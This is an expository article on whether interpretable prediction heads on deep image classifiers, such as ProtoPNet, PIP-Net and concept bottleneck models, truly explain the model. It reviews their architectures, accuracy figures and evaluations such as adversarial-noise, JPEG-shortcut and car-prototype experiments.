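# Readable prediction heads on opaque neural networks: do they explain the model or move the unexplained part?

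## What a readable head is, and what it leaves unexplained

Interpretable machine learning is the study of predictive models whose workings a person can follow. Deep neural networks are its hardest case. A deep network uses millions of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into a prediction. A training procedure gradually adjusts these weights until most of the predictions are right. A person can inspect every weight and still learn almost nothing about how the network reaches its predictions.

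One response to an opaque network is to leave it unchanged and fit a second, simpler model that explains it. Researchers call these explanations post-hoc and worry that they may not be faithful, meaning they may not match what the network computes. The other response is to use a simple model from the start. This works on a table with columns such as age and blood pressure, but it works badly on images, where a single pixel means almost nothing.

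Many recent designs try to have it both ways. A deep network still processes the raw input, but its output is a list of numbers meant for human eyes, and a small final stage that anyone can inspect turns those numbers into the prediction. The deep part is the backbone, or feature extractor. The small stage is the head, and each number that passes from one to the other is a unit. With $x$ for the input, $g$ for the backbone and $h$ for the head, the prediction is

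$$y = h(g(x)).$$

The head can take several forms. In a concept bottleneck model, each unit is a score for a property that people can name, such as "yellow belly", and the head computes the label from those scores. In a prototype model such as the bird classifier ProtoPNet, each unit measures how closely some patch of the image resembles a patch of a training image. In an additive model, the prediction is a sum of terms that a reader can inspect one at a time.

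*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) traces additive models to 1986 and gives their general form as $F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, with one curve $f_i$ for each feature $x_i$. If $x_i$ is a patient's age, anyone can plot the curve and see the whole effect of age on the prediction. Readable heads keep the sum but replace features such as age with learned units, and this substitution gives rise to the disagreement over whether they explain the model.

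### Simple arithmetic is not enough

It is common for a deep network to end in a weighted sum. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averages its last layer of features into 2,048 numbers and passes them through a single linear layer with 1,000 outputs, one per class, according to *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* from the neural network library PyTorch. Few people would call ResNet-50 interpretable, though it consists of a backbone with 2,048 units and a linear head.

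Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, share this view of deep networks and tested what people could learn from the last layer. They showed crowd workers pictures of five features that the ordinary layer uses for some class, along with the weights, but withheld the name of the class. The workers then picked which of three photographs they thought the model would score highest. They were right 35.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Part of the reason is that five features are a small sample of the 2,048 available, and Wong and colleagues got better results from a head that used far fewer of the same features. Still, the simplicity of a weighted sum hardly helped the workers, because readers need to understand the features before they can understand a sum of them.

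In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls the missing property decomposability, which means that every input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. A decision tree is decomposable when each branching point corresponds to a plain phrase like "diastolic blood pressure over 150". The inputs must also be individually interpretable, which rules out models that run on anonymous or highly engineered features. Lipton used this condition to question the habit of calling linear models interpretable and deep networks uninterpretable. To compete on accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs, whereas a deep network usually works on raw ones that people understand, such as words or photographs.

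A readable head on a deep network loses that advantage because its inputs are the backbone's outputs, which are heavily engineered features computed by 23 million trained parameters. Naming a unit "yellow belly" doesn't change this by itself. Whether the unit's value rises and falls with yellow bellies depends on the trained network, and nobody can tell from the head's weights alone. Sokol and Vogt (2023) discuss nearly this case in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*. They write that a linear model with few weights forgoes its interpretability when it is trained on complex learned features, and that reasoning about it is of little help.

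### Three questions about one prediction

Arguments about these models often go wrong because people answer one question and take themselves to have answered another. There are three to keep apart:

1. What does the head do with the units?
2. What does each unit respond to in the input?
3. How does the backbone compute it?

A readable head settles what happens to the units and leaves the rest open.

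A readable head shows exactly how the unit values produce the score. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a head scores "cardinal" as 2.0 times "red crest" plus 1.5 times "black face" minus 1.0 times "yellow belly". With unit values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the total is 2.9. Setting "red crest" to zero by hand lowers the total to 1.1. This kind of edit is called an intervention. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a user overrides any subset of the concept values and the head recomputes the label from the edited list.

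Intervening on a unit can change the prediction only if the network uses that unit to compute it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts its design with a network that predicts concepts and label side by side from shared features. Editing a predicted concept in that network doesn't change the label, because the label isn't computed from the concepts. *This Looks Like That* (2018), the paper behind ProtoPNet, describes a similar problem with prototypes that researchers pick out after training. The network doesn't use these prototypes in its computation, so explanations based on them are not always faithful. A head that computes the label only from its units avoids this problem, because its explanation is the actual computation from units to label.

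Koh and colleagues caution, however, that an intervention changes the model's value for a concept, not the concept in the world. Deleting "bone spur" from the list shows how the prediction depends on that entry, not what surgery would do for the knee. A unit's weight also depends on which other units are in the sum. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. The weight on "red crest" could likewise change sign depending on which other units the head includes.

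A head is also limited by its list of concepts. The list is complete if, once the concepts $c$ are known, the input $x$ adds nothing that helps to predict the label $y$. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, call this condition concept completeness and write it as $y \perp x \mid c$. If two species share every listed attribute and differ only in leg colour, which is unlisted, no head can tell them apart using the true attribute values. Either accuracy suffers or, as Knab and colleagues note, the missing information reaches the head in some other way and the scores no longer represent only the listed concepts.

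What a unit responds to is a question about the backbone's behaviour, and here even location is uncertain. The receptive field of a feature is the region of the input that can influence it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a plain stack of layers:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the window that layer $l$ looks through and $s_i$ is the step by which layer $i$ moves its window. Two layers with windows of width 3 and steps of 1 give a field 5 pixels wide. If the lower layer moves in steps of 2, the field grows to 7, and dozens of layers take it much further. The code library that Araujo and colleagues released with the article lists 483 pixels for a version of ResNet-50, a model that usually takes images 224 pixels wide. Every feature in the last layer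 can therefore depend on the whole picture, including one that a heat map places neatly on a bird's beak. (The receptive field is only an outer limit. It marks what could matter, and much of it may in practice count for little.)

Even if we knew which part of an image matched a prototype, we would not know whether shape, colour or texture produced the match, as Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) observe in *This looks like what?*, a survey of prototype models. The survey lists three reasons people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can verify the first two from the architecture, but the third is a claim about the backbone and needs separate evidence.

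A readable head also leaves unexplained how the backbone computes each unit. Tests might establish what the "yellow belly" unit responds to without revealing the mechanism, just as someone can learn that a smoke alarm goes off for both smoke and steam without seeing its circuit diagram. *MCPNet* (2024) argues that explanations drawn only from a network's last features reveal just part of the decision process, and that without the lower and middle layers they are neither fully faithful nor useful. That is a stricter standard than most designers of readable heads have set themselves.

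### A copied score and a count of weights

The difference between these questions is easiest to see in a deliberately trivial model, a trained bird classifier that outputs only its score for "cardinal". The backbone is everything up to and including that score, and the head is $h(u) = u$, which copies the score.

This model passes every test of the head, yet the reader still knows nothing about why the network calls this bird a cardinal. The head has a single weight, equal to 1. Interventions work, since changing the unit from 0.93 to 0.02 changes the prediction. The unit lies on the path to the prediction, and its name is a word that any birdwatcher knows. The list of concepts is also complete, because a true answer to "is it a cardinal?" determines the label.

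A head explains only how its units produce the label. If its single unit is already a score for "cardinal", the head just copies that score and has nothing to explain. If the units are instead "red crest", "black face" and "thick orange bill", the head shows how much each visible property contributes to the prediction. But the backbone might first identify the bird as a cardinal and then raise all three scores because cardinals have these features. The head would then look informative, even though the three scores only restated the backbone's classification.

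A concept's score can depend on something other than the concept it is named after. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) describe a model that gave a photograph of a bird a probability of 86.4% for "gray forehead". When they removed the bird's whole head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%. A heat map of the regions behind the score highlighted the underside of the body. Inspecting the weights on "gray forehead" would not have revealed this problem. This is one picture, chosen to illustrate the problem, so it is little evidence of how common the problem is.

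The bird classifier of Koh and colleagues uses 112 attributes to tell apart 200 species. Its head is a single linear layer with 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, plus a constant per species. That's a lot to take in at once, but a reader interested in one species needs only 112 of the weights. The backbone is Inception-v3, for which PyTorch's *torchvision.models.inception v3* lists 27,161,264 parameters, including a thousand-class output layer that a bird classifier doesn't need. A ResNet-50 backbone is easier to count, because the full network has 25,557,032 parameters and removing the 2,049,000 in its last layer leaves 23,508,032. With either backbone, there are roughly a thousand opaque parameters for each readable weight.

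Lipton describes a stricter kind of transparency, simulatability, which requires that a person could step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. For one species, the head's calculation is 112 multiplications and a sum, which would take a person an afternoon at most. Inception-v3 uses 5.71 billion operations per image by PyTorch's count, which would take about 180 years at one operation a second. Parameter and operation counts are crude measures of how much there is to explain, since a large computation can have a short description, but nobody has such a description for these backbones.

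### Relocated opacity, and the case for a checkable step

This leads directly to the objection that a readable head leaves the hard-to-understand computation intact and merely moves it upstream, into the backbone. In a bird classifier, for example, it was always easy to understand why a bird with a red crest and a black face is labelled a cardinal, but how the network gets from pixels to "red crest" is still unexplained. Huang and colleagues argue that the mapping from input to concepts remains a black box, which undermines trust in the transparent step that follows. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) makes the corresponding point about prototypes, that two patches can be close together among the backbone's features and yet have no likeness a person would recognise.

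Defenders mostly accept this description but dispute what follows from it. Knab and colleagues speak of "selective interpretability", in which the reasoning is open at the level of concepts but feature extraction may stay complex. This lets users check the concepts. In their example, a model mistakes a living room for a bedroom because it gives "bed" a score of 0.8. A user can see that there is no bed, set the score to zero and get the right answer without knowing why the backbone detected one. The user also learns that the fault lay in detection, not in the step from concepts to label. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist making the same kind of correction when a model mistakes an x-ray artifact for a bone spur. She couldn't describe how her own visual system finds bone spurs either, and Lipton remarks that humans meet none of his definitions of transparency.

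The reply depends on each score measuring the concept it is named for. Koh and colleagues state explicitly that interventions are valid only to the extent that the predicted concepts match the true ones. They propose estimating this match from the accuracy of the concept scores on new data, and add in a footnote that a skewed set of test images can leave spurious correlations undetected. If nearly every gray-foreheaded bird in the test set has the same underside, a gray-forehead score that actually tracks undersides will look highly accurate.

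A critic can fairly say that this is the same opacity with a reassuring name, but the name makes it possible to test whether a score depends on what it is named for. Huang and colleagues could show that the "gray forehead" score was mislabeled because a score for foreheads should change when the forehead is removed. The 1,307th feature of ResNet-50 can't be tested this way because it has no name.

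## ProtoPNet: classifying birds by resemblance to training images

Each unit in ProtoPNet is labelled with a patch from a training photograph instead of a name, and its value measures how closely some part of a new image resembles that patch. Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, most of them at Duke University, wanted a model that explains itself roughly as an ornithologist would, by pointing to parts of a bird and comparing them with typical parts of a species. The title of their paper, *This Looks Like That*, refers to this comparison. Like a name, the patch makes the unit testable, because when the value is high, the matching part of the new image should look like the patch to a person.

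### From photograph to class score

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Training uses only the species labels, with no information about where the beak or wing is.

The backbone is an ordinary image classifier with its last layer replaced by two small ones. It turns a photograph 224 pixels wide into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 grid positions holds a feature vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. A prototype is a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, or 2,000 in all.

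To classify a photograph, the model compares every prototype with every grid position. It computes the squared distance between the two vectors,

$$d^2 = \sum_k (z_k - p_k)^2,$$

where $z$ is the feature vector at that position and $p$ is the prototype. It then converts the distance into a similarity:

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. The model keeps only the largest of a prototype's 49 similarities, and this number is the unit. It measures how close the best match in the picture is to the prototype. The model does not use the position of that match in its prediction.

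The prediction head scores each of the 200 species with a weighted sum of the 2,000 units. It has one weight for each pairing of prototype and species, or 400,000 altogether. In the paper's main example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing. The model multiplies each similarity by its weight and adds the results to get the species' total. It then predicts the species with the highest total.

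Training has three stages. In the first, the head's weights are fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species, while the backbone and the prototypes are trained together. This stage adds two distance penalties to the usual penalty for wrong answers. One penalizes training images that have no patch near a prototype of their own species, and the other penalizes patches that are near prototypes of other species. Both depend only on species labels and distances, not on how the patches look to a person.

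After the first stage, each prototype is a learned vector with no picture. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same species, and that image becomes the prototype's picture. The third stage retrains only the head and pushes the weights between prototypes and other species towards zero. This reduces reasoning of the form "it is this species because it doesn't resemble that one".

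Projection moves the prototypes after the backbone has adapted to them, which could spoil predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for images that the model classified correctly beforehand. If the prototypes move only a short way, and some further conditions hold, the correct species loses at most

$$m \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

from its total and no wrong species gains more than that. Here $m$ is the number of prototypes per species, and $\delta$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. With ten prototypes per species the limit is between 6.9 and 8.1. The theorem therefore guarantees an unchanged answer only when the top two totals are at least 13.9 apart, a wide margin for a model in which one good match adds about 6.

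For display, the software enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and colours it as a heat map. It then draws a box around the top 5% of values. The user sees the boxed patch of the new bird, the patch that supplied the prototype, the similarity and the weight.

### The score depends on distance alone

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and natural logarithms, the similarity formula gives an exact match ($d^2 = 0$) a score of $\log(1/0.0001) = 9.21$. The score falls to $\log(1.1/0.1001) = 2.40$ at $d^2 = 0.1$ and to $\log(2/1.0001) = 0.69$ at $d^2 = 1$, so most of the scale covers very small distances. The woodpecker's scores of 6.499 and 4.392 correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. Each of the 128 features lies between 0 and 1, so the squared distance could be as large as 128.

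The only information about the patches in the formula is $d$. In an invented example, feature vectors have three entries and a prototype from a cardinal's crest is (0.2, 0.7, 0.4). The crest of a new bird gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), and a patch of wet gravel in another photograph gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.5). Both squared distances are 0.01, so both patches score 4.61 and add the same amount to the total for "cardinal". The head receives only this score, so it can't distinguish the gravel from the crest.

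Only experiments can show whether a trained backbone would ever put gravel close to crests. *This Looks Like That* infers from a small distance that the patch has a similar concept to the prototype. That would follow if the backbone put patches close together only when they look alike, but training rewards closeness that helps to separate species. If the cardinals in the training set often stood on gravel, training would do little to keep gravel and crests apart.

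### Accuracy beside the plain backbone

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet to the same backbones with an ordinary head, using photographs cropped to the bird. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Plain backbone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
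| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

The prototypes reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and with the older VGG backbones they increased it. Adding up the class totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a reader then has to examine 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. On uncropped photographs, which are harder to classify, three single networks reached between 72.7% and 75.7%.

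These figures are probably a little high. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, 2024) found in the released code that test-set accuracy influenced the training of ProtoPNet and of the image classifiers others had built on it. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, 2025) retrained ProtoPNet on cropped photographs with separate validation data, and it reached 70.2%. They also changed other parts of the training and expected this to lower accuracy, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the test set's influence.

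### The case for calling it interpretable

Rudin's group bases its case for ProtoPNet on the claim in *This Looks Like That* that the model's explanations are "actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". The similarity score of 6.499 beside the picture of the woodpecker's head is the number that the prediction head multiplies by a weight. If that score falls by 1, the total for the species falls by exactly the weight. An explanation can be called faithful if it displays the quantities the model computes with, and by this test the similarity scores are faithful by construction.

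The paper also compares ProtoPNet with attention models, which highlight the regions that matter most to a prediction but don't connect them to any earlier case. ProtoPNet makes that connection by showing which parts of training images those regions resemble.

This defence concerns the step from units to label. Chen and colleagues say they don't try to measure how interpretable the units are, partly because the labelled data available for such measurements didn't suit fine-grained bird recognition. Their evidence about the units is a set of pictures, in which the patches nearest to one prototype are all heads of black-footed albatrosses and those nearest to another are all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. They report that this pattern generally holds and that most exceptions are background patches, which an automatic step can remove. The pictures are persuasive, but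 they show only a small sample of the 2,000 prototypes.

The display also shows only part of the sum. Schlinge and colleagues found that an average CUB photograph had 1,348 ProtoPNet prototypes with a similarity above a tenth of the highest one. But 99.3% of the weights in their heads were practically zero, which leaves about 2,800 working weights, or 14 per species. A reader could look through 14 comparisons, but explanations usually show only the strongest few.

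*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) tests whether the comparisons ProtoPNet displays are enough to determine its prediction. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the prediction whatever the remaining facts turn out to be. By this standard, nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations for the models in the study were "misleading, or optimistic". The displayed comparisons were real terms in the sum, but other terms that the user couldn't see might still have changed the result. The explanations that did guarantee the prediction were much larger for misclassified images, where a user would most want a short account. The study trained one ProtoPNet per dataset, so its finding covers only a handful of models, but its test of faithfulness is stricter than the one Rudin's group used.

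### Moving a head onto a stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the units themselves. They argue that a displayed match explains something only if the model rates the patches as similar for the same reasons a viewer would. Otherwise the viewer would have to interpret feature vectors from an opaque backbone. So patches that are close in the model's feature space must look similar to people, and vice versa.

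Their first experiment looked for patches that the model scores as similar but that look nothing alike. It started with a photograph and a prototype that ProtoPNet matched sensibly, such as a head prototype matched to the bird's head. The researchers then used optimisation to find faint noise that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. The noise could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice. They considered only photographs that the model classified correctly both with and without the noise.

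To measure how often this works, they tried the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 photographs. The noise moved the best match of at least one of the five on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. The rate for any single prototype may be lower, because one success in five was enough. The label can stay right because the prediction head receives only the largest similarity for each prototype, so its sum can stay the same even if that value now comes from the bird's stomach instead of its head.

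Hoffmann and colleagues concede that this result is not very surprising. A defender of ProtoPNet could add that almost any neural network can be fooled by noise optimised against it, and that ordinary photographs of birds don't contain such noise. The second experiment used JPEG compression, which does occur in ordinary data. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, saved all their images as heavily compressed JPEG files, at 20% quality, and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture of compressed and unaltered images. Such a mixture might arise by accident if a dataset drew on two sources.

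When the test images had the same mixture of compression, the models with the three backbones reached accuracies of 80.2%, 82.1% and 81.1%. Each is higher than the same backbone reached in the researchers' ordinary training, as one would expect if compression revealed which half of the species the bird belonged to. On the original test images, the accuracies fell to 44.8%, 46.1% and 49.6%. The similarities to the top prototypes also fell, although the photographs looked almost the same to a person.

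An ordinary network would probably have picked up the same shortcut. The more important flaw is in the explanation, which showed a bird part next to a similar bird part and gave viewers no way to see that compression marks were contributing to the score.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried a repair for each fault. They countered the noise with adversarial training, which adds deliberately disturbed images to the training data. The noise's success rates fell from 99.5% to 34.0% and from 93.0% to 27.0%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, a loss few users would accept. They countered the compression by compressing random images of all species during training, and accuracy on the original test images returned to between 76% and 78%. This fix is easy and effective for anyone who already suspects compression, but a person who relied on the display to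 discover the problem would not have known to apply it.

### Heat maps and the whole image

In a report from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), Carmichael and colleagues found that the yellow box in the display gives a mostly false impression that the match comes from the patch inside it. They calculated how much of the image the receptive field of each grid position covers. The average was 100% for most of the backbones in earlier prototype models, and the lowest was about 70%, for VGG-19. The box surrounds only the top 5% of the heat map.

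The software draws the heat map by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid to the size of the photograph, on the assumption that each grid position describes the corresponding part of the picture. Carmichael and colleagues point out that a network could swap the rows and columns of its grid, and the software would still draw neat boxes, but in the wrong places. Trained networks don't usually do anything so extreme, but the heat map can't show whether the assumption holds.

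Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, examined the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet. One rusty blackbird prototype shows the bird's neck, but on the closest test images the heat map peaked anywhere from the eyes to the beak to the neck. Another visualisation, which traces a similarity back through the network's layers, highlighted the beak for a prototype that seemed to show the back of a merganser's head. Five of the ten western grebe prototypes showed necks. Participants in a user study judged many of the prototypes to be of little use for understanding.

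To fix this, Carmichael and colleagues built a model called PixPNet. It takes its features from an earlier layer of the backbone, where each position depends on less of the image, and it draws the heat map from the exact receptive fields. It also replaces the head's 400,000 weights with a plain sum, so the explanation of a species' total consists of only ten similarities.

One test compared the two kinds of heat map by starting from an image of random noise and putting back the real pixels, beginning with those the heat map ranked highest. The better the heat map, the fewer pixels it should take to restore the original similarity. In a version of the network where each position depends on 9.7% of the image, it took 13.0% of the pixels with the new heat map and 84.1% with the old one. In a version where each position depends on 22.8% of the image, the figures were 21.4% and 99.9%.

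Limiting receptive fields lowers accuracy somewhat. On uncropped photographs, PixPNet reached 75.3% accuracy with receptive fields covering 9.7% of the image, 79.8% with 52.5%, and 81.8% with a backbone whose positions depend on the whole image. Even the most restricted version is about as accurate as the single ProtoPNets on uncropped photographs. In a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, 9.7% is a square of roughly 70 × 70 pixels, enough for a bird's head in many pictures.

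With small receptive fields, the patch on display is the one the network compares with the prototype, but the evidence is mixed on whether the two look alike. Carmichael and colleagues counted how many prototypes land on the same annotated body part in at least 80% of images. The share was 66.9% for the version with 9.7% receptive fields, against 24.9% for ProtoPNet. They also added noise to the images and checked whether prototypes stayed on the same parts. The restricted version did worse on this test, scoring 45.0% against 58.9%. A smaller receptive field stops a neck prototype from using the sky in the far corner of the image, but the prototype can still respond to something other than necks within that field.

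### The sun or the dog

A prototype can also stand for two things at once. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, illustrate this with clip-art scenes of two children, who are happy if the scene contains a sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither. ProtoPNet's training favors prototypes that images of the same class share, and the happy class includes both scenes with suns and scenes with dogs. The model could therefore place suns and dogs close together in its feature space and use one prototype for both, where a person would expect two. The head would classify the scenes correctly and be very short, but its one picture might show a dog even when the evidence in the new image was a sun.

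This is a thought experiment about what such models could learn, and Nauta and colleagues don't report how often a trained model does it on these scenes. They measured something similar on birds. For each prototype, they took the ten most similar image patches and calculated the share that contained the same annotated body part. This share, which they call purity, averaged 0.46 for ProtoPNet on test images, so even the most common body part was missing from more than half of a prototype's best matches on average.

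PIP-Net changes the training so that the model learns about visual similarity before it learns about species. It does away with stored prototype vectors. Each position in the feature grid holds one number per prototype, and these numbers are positive and add up to 1, so they work like probabilities that the patch belongs to each prototype. During the first phase, the software makes two altered versions of each image, with changes that a person would regard as minor, and compares the numbers at matching positions. The penalty is

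$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} \log\big(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\big),$$

where $z'$ and $z''$ are the lists of numbers at the same position in the two versions and $HW$ is the number of positions. If both versions assign the patch wholly to the same prototype, the product is 1 and the penalty is 0. If both split it evenly between two prototypes, the product is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. Training thus favours one clear prototype per patch, and the same one after a change of lighting or framing. A second penalty requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images, because otherwise the model could assign everything to a single prototype. Only after this phase does training with species labels begin. The head then allows no negative weights.

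With a ResNet-50 backbone, purity rose to 0.65, and with the newer ConvNeXt backbone it reached 0.93. Accuracy on CUB was 82.0% and 84.3% respectively, and explaining the predicted species took only four or five prototypes on average. These improvements are large, but they didn't all come from the new training. The ProtoPNet in the comparison used a ResNet and scored 0.46, so the fair comparison is with the ResNet version's 0.65. The further rise to 0.93 came from changing the backbone. After the first phase alone, before training with any species labels, the ResNet version's purity was only 0.29, lower than ProtoPNet's.

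The penalties reward the model for giving a patch the same prototype in two versions of an image, but neither directly prevents a sun and a dog from sharing a prototype, as long as the other prototypes are used elsewhere. Purity doesn't fully settle what a prototype represents either, because it records which body part a patch contains, not what the prototype responds to there. A prototype that always activates on wings might be responding to blue. Nauta and colleagues suggest that some low-purity prototypes represent a colour, such as "anything bright blue", which a person could understand despite the low score.

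PIP-Net gives up the direct link between a prototype and a training patch, which Rudin's group considered important. After projection, a ProtoPNet prototype is exactly the feature vector of one training patch, so the model compares new images with the features of the patch it displays. PIP-Net's pictures are examples that score highly on a unit. They may describe the unit better, but the model doesn't compare new images with them. PIP-Net would not meet the standard set by Carmichael and colleagues, which requires every prototype to correspond directly to an image patch.

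Prototypes that mix several concepts are still a problem. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents YoursProtoP, a method that looks for such prototypes and splits them with the user's help. On synthetic pictures of birds, it split one into "a red wing with a leg" and "a leg only". This is an improvement, although the first still combines two parts.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT, a prototype model with a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) as its backbone, to classify birds. They then replaced each stored prototype with the closest match they could find among photographs of cars, and briefly retrained the model. With the best of three backbones, the model still identified 85.7% of the birds, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.6% with the largest backbone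 and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest.

So a bird classifier's predictions can be explained almost entirely by resemblance to cars, with very little loss of accuracy. In one example, the main reason for predicting a least auklet was that the bird's eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Another prototype matched black wings to black car doors. As in the example of the gravel and the crest, the patches look quite different to a person, but this real network gives them feature vectors close enough for one to serve in place of the other in the classification.

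The experiment doesn't show that the similarities are arbitrary. Baniecki and Biecek chose the closest car patches from a large collection, and many of them share a colour or a rough shape with the bird part. An eye and a headlight, for example, are both round and shiny. The retraining could also adjust the head to compensate for poor matches, and accuracy was lower without it. But the experiment does show that accuracy is not evidence that the pictures explain the model's predictions, because a model can identify the bird correctly while its prototypes show parts of cars. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people who see only small patches may not notice, because they tend to look for a resemblance and find one. They conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable".

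Pictures can mislead in older prototype designs as well. Before ProtoPNet, Rudin's group used a decoder, a second network that produces an image from a prototype vector. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) built a decoder-based model for handwritten digits whose visualisations agreed with "0" while its internal workings fitted "1" better. ProtoPNet projects its prototypes onto real patches instead of using a decoder, which prevents this particular mismatch between picture and vector. But projection can't guarantee that the vector encodes what a person notices in the patch.

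Schlinge and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 22 measures on four datasets. They tested ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, a variant in which species share prototypes, all with the same ResNet-50 backbone. PIP-Net was the most accurate on CUB, at 74.0% against 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. It had about 68 active prototypes per image where ProtoPNet had 1,348. When the researchers changed brightness, contrast and colour slightly and added noise, blur and mild JPEG compression, PIP-Net's matches moved least. Training for perceptual similarity therefore helps with the kind of fault that Hoffmann and colleagues found, at least for ordinary disturbances. (The test didn't use noise that someone had optimised against the model.)

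The same evaluation is less reassuring about what the prototypes respond to. Schlinge and colleagues infer from the distances between ProtoPNet's feature vectors that its backbone mainly encodes generic shape and colour, with little separation into body parts. PIP-Net did much better on this measure, but its prototypes overlapped the background more than ProtoPNet's. Removing the supposed background prototypes from ProtoPNet lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%. The researchers take this as a sign that the background affects the predictions, though the drop is smaller than the variation between runs.

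*Beyond $L_2$* (August 2026) extends the formal explanations described earlier from ProtoPNet's squared distance to other designs, including some that measure the angle between vectors and others that treat a prototype as a probability distribution instead of a point. These explanations can show which comparisons were enough to determine an answer. They take the comparisons as given, so they make the account of the head more exact, but the resemblance has to be tested in other ways.

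Most of the evidence still comes from birds and cars. Baniecki and Biecek complained in 2025 that the field had stagnated on those two datasets and that nobody had provided prototype networks trained on ImageNet, the usual large benchmark for image classification. PIP-Net had covered part of ImageNet in 2023, scoring 85% on 158 classes, compared with 91% for a plain ConvNeXt. Its prototypes were also very pure there, at 92% by a similar measure, so the approach is not confined to birds. But the six-point drop in accuracy is larger than any in the original CUB table.

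For applications where security matters, Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models instead, because the concepts in those models are labeled from the start. They argue that this prevents anyone from swapping a wing for a car door while keeping the same training procedure, and that any shortcut the model learns will at least have a name.

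## Concept bottleneck models on birds and knee X-rays

Before training a concept bottleneck model, people decide what each unit should stand for. Koh and colleagues, at Stanford and Google, therefore used training examples with three parts: an image $x$, a label $y$ such as a bird species, and a list $c$ of concept labels recording what people saw. If such a model learns a shortcut, the shortcut will have a name, as Baniecki and Biecek hoped, but the name may not describe it correctly.

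### Two losses and three ways of training

Almost any image classifier can become a concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept and train each unit to match its concept label. The layers up to and including this one are the backbone $g$, and the layers after it are the head $h$. During training, the label loss $L_Y$ penalizes errors in the predicted label, and the concept loss $L_C$ penalizes errors in each concept score.

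Independent training fits the two parts separately. The backbone learns to predict concept labels from images, while the head learns to predict $y$ from the concept labels that people supplied. The head receives the backbone's imperfect scores only once the model is in use. Sequential training fits the backbone in the same way but then trains the head on the backbone's scores, so the head can adapt to the backbone's usual mistakes. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

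$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(h(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

Here $i$ runs over the training images and $j$ over the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count.

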